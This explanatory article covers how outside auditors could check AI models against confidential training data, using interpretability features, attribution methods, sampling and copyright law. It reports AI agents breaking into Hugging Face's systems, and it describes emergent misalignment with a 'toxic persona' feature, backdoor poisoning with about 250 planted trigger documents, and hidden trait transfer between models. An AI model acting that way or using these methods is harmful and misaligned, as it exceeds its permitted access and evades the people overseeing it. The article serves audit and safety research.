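# How outside auditors could check AI models against confidential or legally restricted training data

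## What would an outside auditor look for in the training data, and what stands in the way?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from text. The company or group that trains a model, called the developer, gathers billions of documents and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computations, until the model predicts that text well. The training corpus is all the data used in training, from the large initial text collection to the small datasets that shape the finished product.

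An auditor is a person or body independent of the developer that examines the model and reports on it. Auditors have some questions that depend on what is in the training data, such as why a model developed an odd behavior or whether it has learned from medical records. Developers almost never let them see that data. Much of it is restricted data, meaning that copyright, privacy, criminal law, contract or trade secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing it freely.

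### The stages of a training corpus

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict what comes next in web pages, books and computer code. For example, after "The patient complained of chest", it should come to favour "pain". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the scale with FineWeb, a published 45-terabyte dataset of English text.

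After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on much smaller sets of worked examples, such as a request to summarise a letter paired with a good summary. They also use preference data, which records which of two answers a judge liked better. Text at any stage may be synthetic, meaning a model wrote it. Reuel and colleagues note that pretraining data lays the basis for a model's overall performance, but preference data has more influence on how well the model serves its users' interests. An auditor who saw only the pretraining text could therefore miss the source of a problem.

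Published descriptions of these corpora are brief. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the training data of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) also published a summary of training content, in which it says that it collected web data between March 2024 and July 2026 and that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". These descriptions are too general for a reader to tell whether the text includes hospital letters.

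### From text to features

A model splits each passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers, called internal activations, vary with context. For example, the word "discharge" produces one pattern in a hospital letter and another in a manual for car batteries.

Each position in the list is called a neuron, and a neuron often does not stand for a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. A common explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models encode far more concepts than they have positions, so the concepts have to share positions. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in a model's internal activity that they take to stand for concepts.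 For example, researchers found a direction that pushes a model towards refusing requests when they strengthen it and away from refusing when they suppress it. Before counting something as a feature, Barez and colleagues want evidence that its activity predicts where the concept appears and that changing this activity changes the related behaviour.

The usual tool for finding features in bulk is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. If h is the list of activations for one token, training searches for a dictionary of directions D and a list of strengths z such that h ≈ Dz and nearly all the entries of z are zero. The standard objective is to minimise the average of

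‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the other term penalises feature activity so that few features stay on, and λ sets the balance between them. With 5,000 activations per token and a dictionary eight times as large, there are 40,000 features to choose from. Designs that cap the number active at once commonly set the cap somewhere between 32 and 150.

The features in the dictionary start out unlabeled. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the feature is most active, called its top-activating examples. The label is a person's or another model's guess at what those passages have in common. If the top passages for one feature were "Pt c/o SOB x 3 days", "BP 140/90, afebrile" and "d/c home on metoprolol", the label would probably be "clinical notes".

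That label is a hypothesis. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that readers project their own concepts onto the passages, that even arbitrarily chosen directions often yield plausible explanations, and that annotators have read different meanings into the same direction when the passages came from different datasets. The dictionary is also incomplete, so an auditor who finds no feature for medical records has not shown that the model lacks one. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

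### What different auditors can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define the terms that most later work uses. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and study the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between, such as seeing the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. Definitions vary slightly between authors. For example, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access.

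Outside-the-box access covers a model's training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. It is separate from the scale from black-box to white-box, which describes access to the model itself. An auditor may hold a full copy of the weights and never see a training document, or read the documents without being able to run the model. According to Casper and colleagues, white-box access alone lets an auditor study internal mechanisms but not evaluate the data, while outside-the-box access alone allows the reverse. Checking a feature against the training data requires both, because the auditor needs the model to compute the activations and the documents to compute them on. The auditor need not hold a copy of either, though. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for arrangements in which an auditor can run any procedure on a model but cannot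 copy its weights.

Evaluators today "rarely — if ever" receive training data, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes growing secrecy about data to competition between companies. Access may remain limited even after a serious incident. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information.

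Goyal and colleagues also ask whether an auditor could substitute one resource for another. They trained small networks to carry out three audit tasks and varied the depth of model access, the amount of data and the computing power. More queries and computing power could partly make up for shallow access in estimating a classifier's bias, but access to the model's internals was decisive in catching a developer who submitted false responses. "Data" in these experiments means the number of queries the auditor may send to the model, so the results don't show whether anything can substitute for the training corpus.

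### A running case: the "clinical notes" feature

Suppose a developer has trained a model on 10 billion documents. A sparse autoencoder finds a feature that the developer labels "clinical notes". Across the whole corpus, the feature fires strongly, meaning that its activity passes a chosen threshold, on 4,000 documents. The auditor has the model's weights, the autoencoder and the label, but the documents stay with the developer.

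The 4,000 documents could be patient records that leaked from a hospital and ended up on the open web. The auditor should then report a privacy breach and test whether the model will reproduce names and diagnoses. They could instead be copyrighted medical textbooks full of specimen notes, which would expose no patients but raise a licensing issue. Or they could be fiction, such as scripts for hospital dramas. A feature like that may track the style of a clinical note whether or not the patient exists, so using it to detect real medical data would produce false alarms. The label and the count of 4,000 are the same in all three cases, so the auditor can tell which report is right only by examining the documents.

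To check a feature's label, the auditor, or someone acting for the auditor, runs the documents in the corpus through the model and autoencoder, records the feature's activity and reads the passages where it fires. Reading only a handful risks missing a whole kind of document. If 3,900 of the documents were fiction and 100 were real records, a random draw of 20 would contain no real record about 60 per cent of the time. Reading only the top-activating examples could be worse, because if scriptwriters exaggerate the style, fiction could fill all the top places.

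An origin check is meant to identify the training documents that gave rise to the feature, which may differ from the documents that now activate it. Every training document influenced the weights, so the feature might have come from a long run of textbook chapters that barely activate it in the finished model. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspect documents, but this is prohibitively expensive for a large model. Training data attribution methods instead estimate which training documents most influenced a behaviour or feature. Greater accuracy requires more computation, and Reuel and colleagues list this trade-off among the unsolved problems.

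Developers can sometimes trace an origin with simpler methods. While testing an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes referred to "Jones Foods", a fictional company from Anthropic's own experiments on AI deception. Staff attributed this to about 150,000 transcripts of those experiments, which Anthropic had released publicly and which had ended up in the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. The names and the unusual format made the source identifiable. An outsider could have guessed the source, since the transcripts were public, but only someone with the corpus could confirm that they were in it and that the instructions were missing. The "clinical notes" feature can't be traced this way, because thousands of sources contain text of that kind.

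An absence check tests whether the corpus contains some kind of material. The auditor in the running case would look for any real patient record in the 10 billion documents, including records in a language or layout to which the feature does not respond. A claim of absence is harder to support than a claim of presence, which needs only one example. The 4,000 documents are one in every 2.5 million, so a random sample of a million documents would miss all of them about two times in three. The auditor would need to draw about 7.5 million to have a 95 per cent chance of catching even one. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content in widely used training datasets.

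Auditors can attempt part of this without access to the training data, by using statistical tests to look for signs in a model's behaviour that it trained on a given text. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes such tests for single documents and whole collections, and a method for identifying the suspicious items in a collection. The tests suit a publisher or hospital that already holds the texts and wants to know whether a developer used them. But an auditor looking for leaked records that nobody has identified has no candidate texts to test. Reuel and colleagues also judge that current methods for finding problematic data without access to the corpus are not robust.

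### What stands in the way

Legal, commercial and practical obstacles stop the developer from giving auditors the corpus, which would be the simplest solution. Copyright law restricts the copying of protected books and articles, and duplicating the corpus would copy all of those it contains. Privacy law protects the people whose names, addresses or diagnoses appear in the text. Some material, above all child sexual abuse imagery, is illegal to possess. Contracts with publishers and data vendors may forbid the developer to share their material. The choice and mixture of sources is a trade secret that would be useful to competitors. A corpus of tens of terabytes is also too large for any team to read and for many auditors to store or process.

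Reuel and colleagues list "privacy-preserving third-party access to datasets" as an open technical problem. Their survey classifies such problems by capacity, such as assessment, access or verification, and by target, such as data, computing power or models. They want this access so that auditors can look for harmful or personal material in the data and researchers can study how the content of a corpus shapes a model's behaviour. The survey lists verification of training data separately, because a developer could show an auditor one dataset and train on another.

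The reasons for developers' reluctance include the cost of assembling a dataset, the risk of leaking intellectual property and, in some cases, the risk of revealing that they knowingly trained on illegally collected data. Better technology could ease the worry about leaks, but it would not reassure a developer who wants to hide its use of illegal data. That problem calls for legal compulsion more than engineering.

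Reuel and colleagues suggest that developers could ease some of the tension by publishing more about the sources, makeup and aggregate characteristics of their datasets. That would help with broad questions but not much with the clinical notes, because a statement that 0.5 per cent of a corpus is medical text would be equally true whether the text came from leaked records, textbooks or fiction. For closer inspection, they point to systems that run approved queries on protected data and to platforms for research on patient records.

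Even a willing developer may be unable to show an auditor the training data. Some methods let a developer train a model on data that the data's owners do not trust it to see, either by leaving the data on the owners' machines or by training on it in encrypted form. A developer that had trained the "clinical notes" model this way could not read the 4,000 documents itself or show them to an auditor.

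## How are features checked against data, and would public text do instead?

The auditor in the running case has the model and the autoencoder but not the developer's documents. The auditor can find plenty of other text on the internet to run through both. Whether that text can replace the developer's documents depends on what the auditor wants to learn.

### Checking a label

The auditor runs a document through the model up to the layer that the autoencoder reads, and records the feature's activity at each token. A document of 800 tokens yields 800 numbers, which the auditor has to reduce to one score before ranking documents. The maximum is high for any document with one strong passage, while the mean is high only if the feature stays active throughout. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ranked a million web documents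 by the mean so that a single token could not put a document at the top. The choice matters for the clinical notes because an auditor who used only the mean would miss a 600-page textbook with two specimen notes, which has a high maximum but a mean near zero.

The auditor then picks passages to read. Researchers often read only those on which a feature is most active. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), for example, GPT-5 received the top 15 texts for a feature and named what they shared. Passages lower in the ranking can look different. In the ranking by Vetter and colleagues, a feature's mean activity fell by a factor of 3 to 15 from the top 1,000 documents to the top 30,000. A safer method is to divide the range of activity into bands, from none to very strong, and draw the same number of passages at random from each. If hospital dramas fill the highest band and real discharge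 letters sit in the one below, an auditor who reads both will notice that the feature tracks a style of writing.

The label that a person or model writes from these passages should be specific enough that new passages could contradict it. For example, "a clinician's abbreviated notes on one patient" rules out drug leaflets and most textbook prose, while "medical text" would fit almost anything the auditor retrieved.

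The auditor then tests the label on passages that weren't used to write it. Someone who sees only the label and the passages predicts which ones activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not, so guessing would get about half right. Their labels averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter scored below 0.62.

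A label's score depends on which inactive passages the auditor uses. Against random web pages, "medical text" would score nearly as well as the narrower label, because almost no random page is medical. Near misses such as veterinary records, insurance forms and nursing textbooks are a harder test. Even a label with 90 per cent accuracy on an evenly split test would not be usable for search. Applied to 10 billion documents, it would pick out 3,600 of the 4,000 on which the feature fires strongly, along with about a billion on which it does not.

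Finally, the auditor tests whether the feature does anything. In steering, the auditor adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αd

where h is the list of activations, d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the feature.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used steering to study emergent misalignment. This happens when a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They started with 2.1 million features of GPT-4o and picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after such fine-tuning. They then steered with each one and kept the ten that controlled the misalignment best. Strengthening the top feature, which they labelled "toxic persona", made the original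 GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the exercise on four models with downloadable weights. They picked 126 features, mainly because their labels suggested things such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. Only 25 of these, when strengthened, produced misaligned answers and left the model coherent. For comparison, they also steered with random features from the same pool of strongly shifted ones. On Google's Gemma 2, the average misalignment rate was 4.63 per cent for the chosen features and 0.06 per cent for the random ones. The labels were therefore informative, but most features with a promising label failed the causal test.

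For the clinical notes, the auditor could strengthen the feature while the model writes an ordinary letter and see whether the model starts using abbreviations like "Pt" and "c/o". This test needs no training data, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the style from real patients' notes, because a feature learned from television scripts could have the same effect.

### Would public text give the same label?

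The label given to a neuron can depend on the text used to examine it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this by finding the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from online novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one of these datasets would have chosen a confident label that the others contradicted.

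Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Random directions looked just as meaningful. Two annotators independently saw a pattern in the ten sentences with the highest activations for 80 per cent of neurons and 82 per cent of random directions, compared with 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets of sentences. The researchers attribute this partly to the way BERT arranges text. Questions, encyclopedia entries and novels occupy separate regions of its activation space, and neighbouring sentences within a region resemble each other. The sentences furthest along any direction in a region therefore tend to be alike, whatever the direction represents.

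The conflicting readings of neuron 221 arose from the narrowness of each dataset, so they are not an argument for using the real corpus. Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of online novels, and two of the readings came from those kinds of text. A developer who gave an auditor an authentic but narrow slice of the corpus could mislead the auditor in the same way. The researchers advise testing on several datasets. The study also predates sparse autoencoders for language models and looked only at top sentences, so it does not show how often a modern label, tested across the whole range, would change.

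Text is also needed earlier, to train the autoencoder. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that autoencoders learn spurious features from text unlike anything the model has learned from. They had each model write the training text for its own autoencoder, giving it only the marker that opens a document and letting it continue. They compared autoencoders trained on this text with others trained on public datasets.

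One of their measures was stability. They trained two autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and paired each feature in one with a feature in the other. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of the two directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means both point the same way. The other measure was the share of "fake" features, which fire on more than 10 per cent of random token sequences.

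Features were more stable when autoencoders were trained on model-written text than on datasets of instructions and answers. For Pythia 2.8B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, autoencoders shared 29 per cent of features when trained on the model's own text and between 13 and 22 per cent when trained on instruction data. But for the smaller Pythia 1.4B, two of the three instruction datasets came within about a tenth of a percentage point of the model's own text.

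Ordinary web text did better than the theory predicted. The table gives Cho and colleagues' results, as percentages, for model-written text and two public collections, the Pile and FineWeb.

| Model | Shared: own text | Shared: the Pile | Shared: FineWeb | Fake: own text | Fake: the Pile | Fake: FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 52.1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2 | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
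| Gemma 2B | 38.8 | 38.9 | 42.3 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Pythia 1.4B | – | – | – | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Pythia 2.8B | – | – | – | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The Pile gave more stable features than model-written text for all five models compared, and FineWeb did so for four. Model-written text had fewer fake features in five of seven cases, but all rates were below 1 per cent. It also did best in 12 of 18 tests of how well a simple classifier worked on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. Cho and colleagues suggest that web collections are varied enough to cover what these models know.

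The Pythia rows matter most for audits because EleutherAI trained those models on the Pile, so they compare a model's real corpus with a public substitute. The real corpus had no advantage. For Pythia 2.8B, the fake-feature rate was 0.45 per cent with the Pile and 0.44 per cent with FineWeb. This evidence is thin because the two collections overlap heavily, the experiment used a release of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, and a low rate of fake features doesn't show that the other features are labelled correctly. Still, it doesn't support the idea that an autoencoder needs the original training text.

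Training on the original text does not guarantee the same features each time either. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on Pythia 160M, using the same part of its own training corpus in the same order and changing only the random seed. The two shared 42 per cent of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared 30 per cent. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear labels that scored well, so they were not simply noise.

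The amount of text also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on fewer tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. In one design for Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. Label scores did not rise steadily over the same range. Training on unusually diverse activations often raised label scores while making the autoencoder worse at reproducing the model's activity. An auditor therefore can't take a high label score as a sign that the autoencoder was trained on enough text or on typical text.

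The auditor should therefore test the developer's own autoencoder. A second one might have no "clinical notes" feature, even if it were trained on the real corpus. The risk is greater for rare material. At 1,000 tokens per document, 500 million tokens make half a million documents, and a random half-million from the example corpus would contain, on average, 0.2 documents from the 4,000 that matter.

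Developers do not always use their own training data to interpret features. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data but interpreted its features using passages from two public datasets, one of web pages and one of chatbot conversations. They may have done this partly to avoid publishing confidential text. In the public data, the "toxic persona" feature responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. This makes it plausible that GPT-4o learned the persona from similar text in pretraining, but the public passages can't show that it did.

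Vetter and colleagues had to use public text because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the four models were trained on. They took a million documents from the web-crawl portion of Dolma 3, an open training corpus, in equal numbers from 24 topics. The documents that most activated the 23 features they studied were about villains, domination and manipulation, or shared a mocking tone. To check that the match was more than superficial, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a feature's top 1,000 documents. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases.

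The same documents did not reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions gave at most 4.6 per cent misaligned answers, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. When Gemma 3 was fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same material, it gave up to 10.4 per cent misaligned answers and few incoherent ones. Pairs written from random documents led to 4.0 per cent in the matching test, so the subject matter had some effect beyond that of the format. Vetter and colleagues conclude only that they have found the kind of content that may have shaped the features. They could not tell whether any given document was in a model's training data.

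Public text is therefore a reasonable substitute for the training data when an auditor wants to find out what a feature responds to, as long as it is broad and includes the relevant kinds of writing. An auditor could collect medical textbooks and drama scripts, invent some patient notes, and see whether the feature fires on all three. If it does, the label should describe a style, but the developer's 4,000 documents could still be any of the three. A public web crawl might contain the same leaked records, since developers draw on such crawls, but it can't show whether the developer's filters removed them, and it won't contain textbooks the developer licensed privately.

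### Tracing a feature to its origin

Influence functions are the best-studied way of asking which training documents are responsible for something a model does. They estimate what would happen if the developer removed one document and trained again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training document z on the model's response to a query q:

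I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's prediction error, called the loss, and ∇L is its gradient, which lists how the loss changes with each weight. The gradient for z shows how training on z moves the weights, and the gradient for q shows which weight changes affect the loss on q. H, the Hessian, describes how the average loss curves as the weights change together, and its inverse corrects for that curvature. A large positive score means the model would probably do worse on q if it had not been trained on z.

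Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model. If the model has 7 billion weights, H has 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, or about 49 quintillion entries. The simplest approximation ignores H and measures how well the two gradients line up. TrackStar estimates H from the gradients of the training documents and queries. K-FAC breaks H into small pieces, one set for each layer. Both need a pass over training data before they can score a document.

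The formula may also not measure what it is meant to. It assumes that training has settled at a point where small changes have smooth effects, but developers usually stop earlier. It also scores one document at a time. If the "clinical notes" feature came from 3,000 similar textbook pages, removing any one page would change almost nothing, because the model could learn the same thing from the others. Each page could then get a low score even though the pages together were the whole cause of the feature.

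Sindlinger and colleagues tested the approximations by retraining small models. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had some property. If only the first model learned the pattern, the removed sentences had evidently taught it, and a good method should rank them near the top. For one grammatical pattern, the use of words like "few" after "there are", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. The figure was at most 30 per cent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and 35 per cent for facts. For the reflexive pronouns, a standard keyword search found the right sentences every time.

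Some of the apparent errors are informative, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn when to write "himself". For facts, though, 66 per cent of the top sentences in the Wikipedia-trained model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. The experiments also compared influence on a correct sentence with influence on a nearly identical wrong one, and for two of the four grammatical patterns the ranking was inadequate without this contrast. An auditor with an unexplained feature will often have no such pair.

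Results on larger models are mixed too. Sindlinger and colleagues cite experiments on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Auditors could use such a ranking to decide where to look, but they couldn't use it to establish that the feature came from leaked records.

These methods normally start from something the model wrote. An auditor studying a feature wants to start from the feature instead. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible by replacing ∇L(q) in the formula with the gradient of the feature's activity on a sample text. The score then estimates how a training document affects the activity of the "clinical notes" feature, whatever words the model produces. Kowal and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples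 were deliberately bad, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining reduced bad behaviour more than when ordinary influence functions did the ranking.

This method is hard to use on pretraining data because it takes so much computation. Kowal and colleagues, who mostly used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, needed 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to invert the Hessian. At that rate, scoring the 4,000 clinical documents would take 78 minutes, and scoring all 10 billion documents would take about 370 years. A developer with 10,000 times as much hardware could do it in two weeks, but larger models and longer documents would take longer.

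They also derived faster versions by dropping terms from the formula. The fastest took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples and measures only how strongly each document's activations point in the feature's direction, which is in effect the first step of a label check. This version worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour in question, but sometimes failed completely when the link was less obvious, as when flawed answers to maths problems made a model malicious. So documents that activate a feature are a good place to start looking for the source of a behaviour, but the real source may not be among them.

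Retraining gives the firmest evidence, but it takes a lot of computation even in small experiments. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions this way. Retraining can also show that a concept didn't come from a small set of sources. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) used an attribution method to identify the 10,000 images that mattered most for a concept, then removed them and retrained the models. A simple detector could still find the concept in the same layer, with the same accuracy. The study tested only two concepts, snakes and a type of visual texture, in image classifiers, so language models may behave differently. But a "clinical notes" feature could easily have similarly diffuse origins, in which case a list of its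 ten most influential documents would be misleading even if the scores were accurate.

Another approach looks for matching text instead of using gradients. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both its OLMo models and their training data, which let Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) build *OLMoTrace*, a tool that searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks those documents by how well they match the whole conversation.

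The search is fast because the team had already built an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. Each step of a search halves the remaining range, so searching 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps. Searching for matches to an average answer, 458 tokens long, took 4.5 seconds on a machine with no graphics processors, though the index needed 40 terabytes of fast storage.

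Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. The model may have learned the same phrase from many places, or put it together from parts. Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, in tests on computer code, OLMoTrace did well on very short passages but fell far behind a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens after someone renamed the variables. A patient's letter with the name and dates altered would cause similar problems for exact matching.

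OLMoTrace also works on what a model writes, so it can't search for a feature directly. An auditor could instead strengthen the "clinical notes" feature and search for the notes that the model then writes. If a distinctive note turned up word for word in a hospital file, the auditor would have strong evidence that the model had memorised it. An index like this is even better for checking text that somebody already has. A hospital could supply a sentence from a known leak, and the developer could check in seconds whether the corpus contains it.

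### How many documents, and how much computing?

Someone who doesn't know what the documents say has to sample. In the running case each random draw has a 4,000 in 10 billion chance of hitting one of the relevant documents, so the probability of finding at least one in n draws is

P = 1 − (1 − 4,000/10,000,000,000)ⁿ

This gives the chances mentioned earlier, about one in three for a million draws and 95 per cent for 7.5 million. An auditor who finds no such documents in a million draws can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the corpus contains fewer than about 30,000 of them. If just 100 of the 4,000 are real patient records, the auditor would have to draw about 300 million documents to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of those records.

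Nobody can read that many documents, but a model can process them. By a common rule of thumb, running text through a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training takes about 6, because working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4. Passing the whole corpus through the model once therefore takes roughly a third of the original training compute, or about a sixth if the autoencoder reads the middle layer and the run stops there. For a leading model, even a sixth would cost far more than an outside auditor could afford. Running a sample of 7.5 million documents through the full model takes much less, about 0.025 per cent of training compute.

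The full pass is more worthwhile if the developer saves the results. Storing one two-byte score per document for a single feature takes 20 gigabytes. The auditor can then sample at random from only the 4,000 documents on which the feature fires. A sample of about 117 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 100 real records, and two people could read it in a day.

The developer can also narrow the search before sampling. Suppose a simple word filter picks out 50 million documents with medical vocabulary, and all 4,000 are among them. A random sample of about 37,500 from that group then gives the same 95 per cent chance as 7.5 million from the whole corpus. But a sample from that group cannot include any document the filter misses. A filter built on English abbreviations would miss hospital letters in Portuguese, so the auditor should still take a random sample from the rest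 of the corpus.

Random sampling is less likely to find harmful documents when only a few are needed to do damage. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. About the same number worked for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. If 250 such documents were planted in a corpus of 10 billion, a random sample of a million would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of including at least one. An auditor would need to sample about 120 million documents to raise that chance to 95 per cent, and would then still have to recognise the planted document. A search for repeated strings might find planted documents that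 all contain the same odd phrase, but a single one could pass for ordinary web junk.

An auditor can't detect a harmful signal by reading the data if the signal has no visible content. Vetter and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper in which Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that looks unrelated to it. In one experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote only sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those sequences came to prefer owls too. The effect depended on the two models sharing the same starting point. Neither reading the sequences nor checking their labels would connect them with owls. For synthetic data of this kind, an auditor would learn more from the developer's records of which model wrote it, and under what instructions, than from the text.

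## What does the law stop an outsider from seeing?

The law may stop a developer from showing an auditor even a small sample of the "clinical notes" documents. Different restrictions apply to different acts, from copying a document to looking at it, so complying with one may not satisfy the others. For example, an auditor who reads on the developer's own screen and takes nothing away makes few copies but still sees the patients' names.

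### Copyright

Reading a book does not infringe its copyright in the US, the EU or the UK. The rightsholder controls copying and some public uses, so much depends on whether an audit makes a new copy, as sending the auditor a drive with the corpus on it clearly does.

Any computer that displays a document or runs it through a model makes temporary copies, and the law on these is less clear. In the US, the Ninth Circuit held in *MAI v. Peak* (1993) that loading a program into memory makes a copy, while the Second Circuit held in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) that data held for 1.2 seconds did not last long enough to count as one. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that people who read a web page need no permission for the copies on their screen and in their browser's cache. But in 2017 it refused to apply this rule to people streaming pirated films, so it may not help an auditor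 reading a pirated textbook.

Saving even short passages for a report makes lasting copies. In *Infopaq* (2009) the Court of Justice held that an extract of 11 words can be protected if it expresses the author's own creativity.

Rightsholders can consent to any of this, but a corpus of 10 billion documents may have millions of rightsholders, so the auditor will usually need a legal exception.

In the US that exception is fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. The most helpful precedent for auditors is *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014). A group of universities had let Google scan their library books and had built a searchable collection of more than 10 million volumes. For a book still in copyright, a search returned only the page numbers where a term appeared and how many times it appeared on each.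 The Second Circuit held that copying whole books for this purpose was fair use, because the search served a different purpose from reading and did not replace the books.

A search of the corpus that returns feature scores and counts is much like HathiTrust's search. If the auditor also reads the passages, the better precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the same court allowed Google to show searchers "snippets" of about an eighth of a page, which Google had made hard to piece together into a book. That comparison fits an auditor who reads a few lines around each point where the feature fires, but not one who reads whole textbooks. Neither case was about an audit, so this is an argument from analogy.

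Rulings on training affect auditors less directly, because they decide whether the developer's own copies are lawful. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. It was the first US appellate decision on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court treated it as an "ordinary copyright case" because Ross was training a competing product, according to Law360's report on the opinion. Ross's tool did not generate text, as the law firm Sterne Kessler noted in *Third Circuit probes fair use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, so the decision may not settle much for chatbots. It has even less bearing on auditors, who aren't selling a substitute for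 anything in the corpus.

Trial judges disagree about whether training language models on books is fair use. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the two main decisions, both from California in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that the training was fair use but that building a general library from pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought such training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had argued their case badly.

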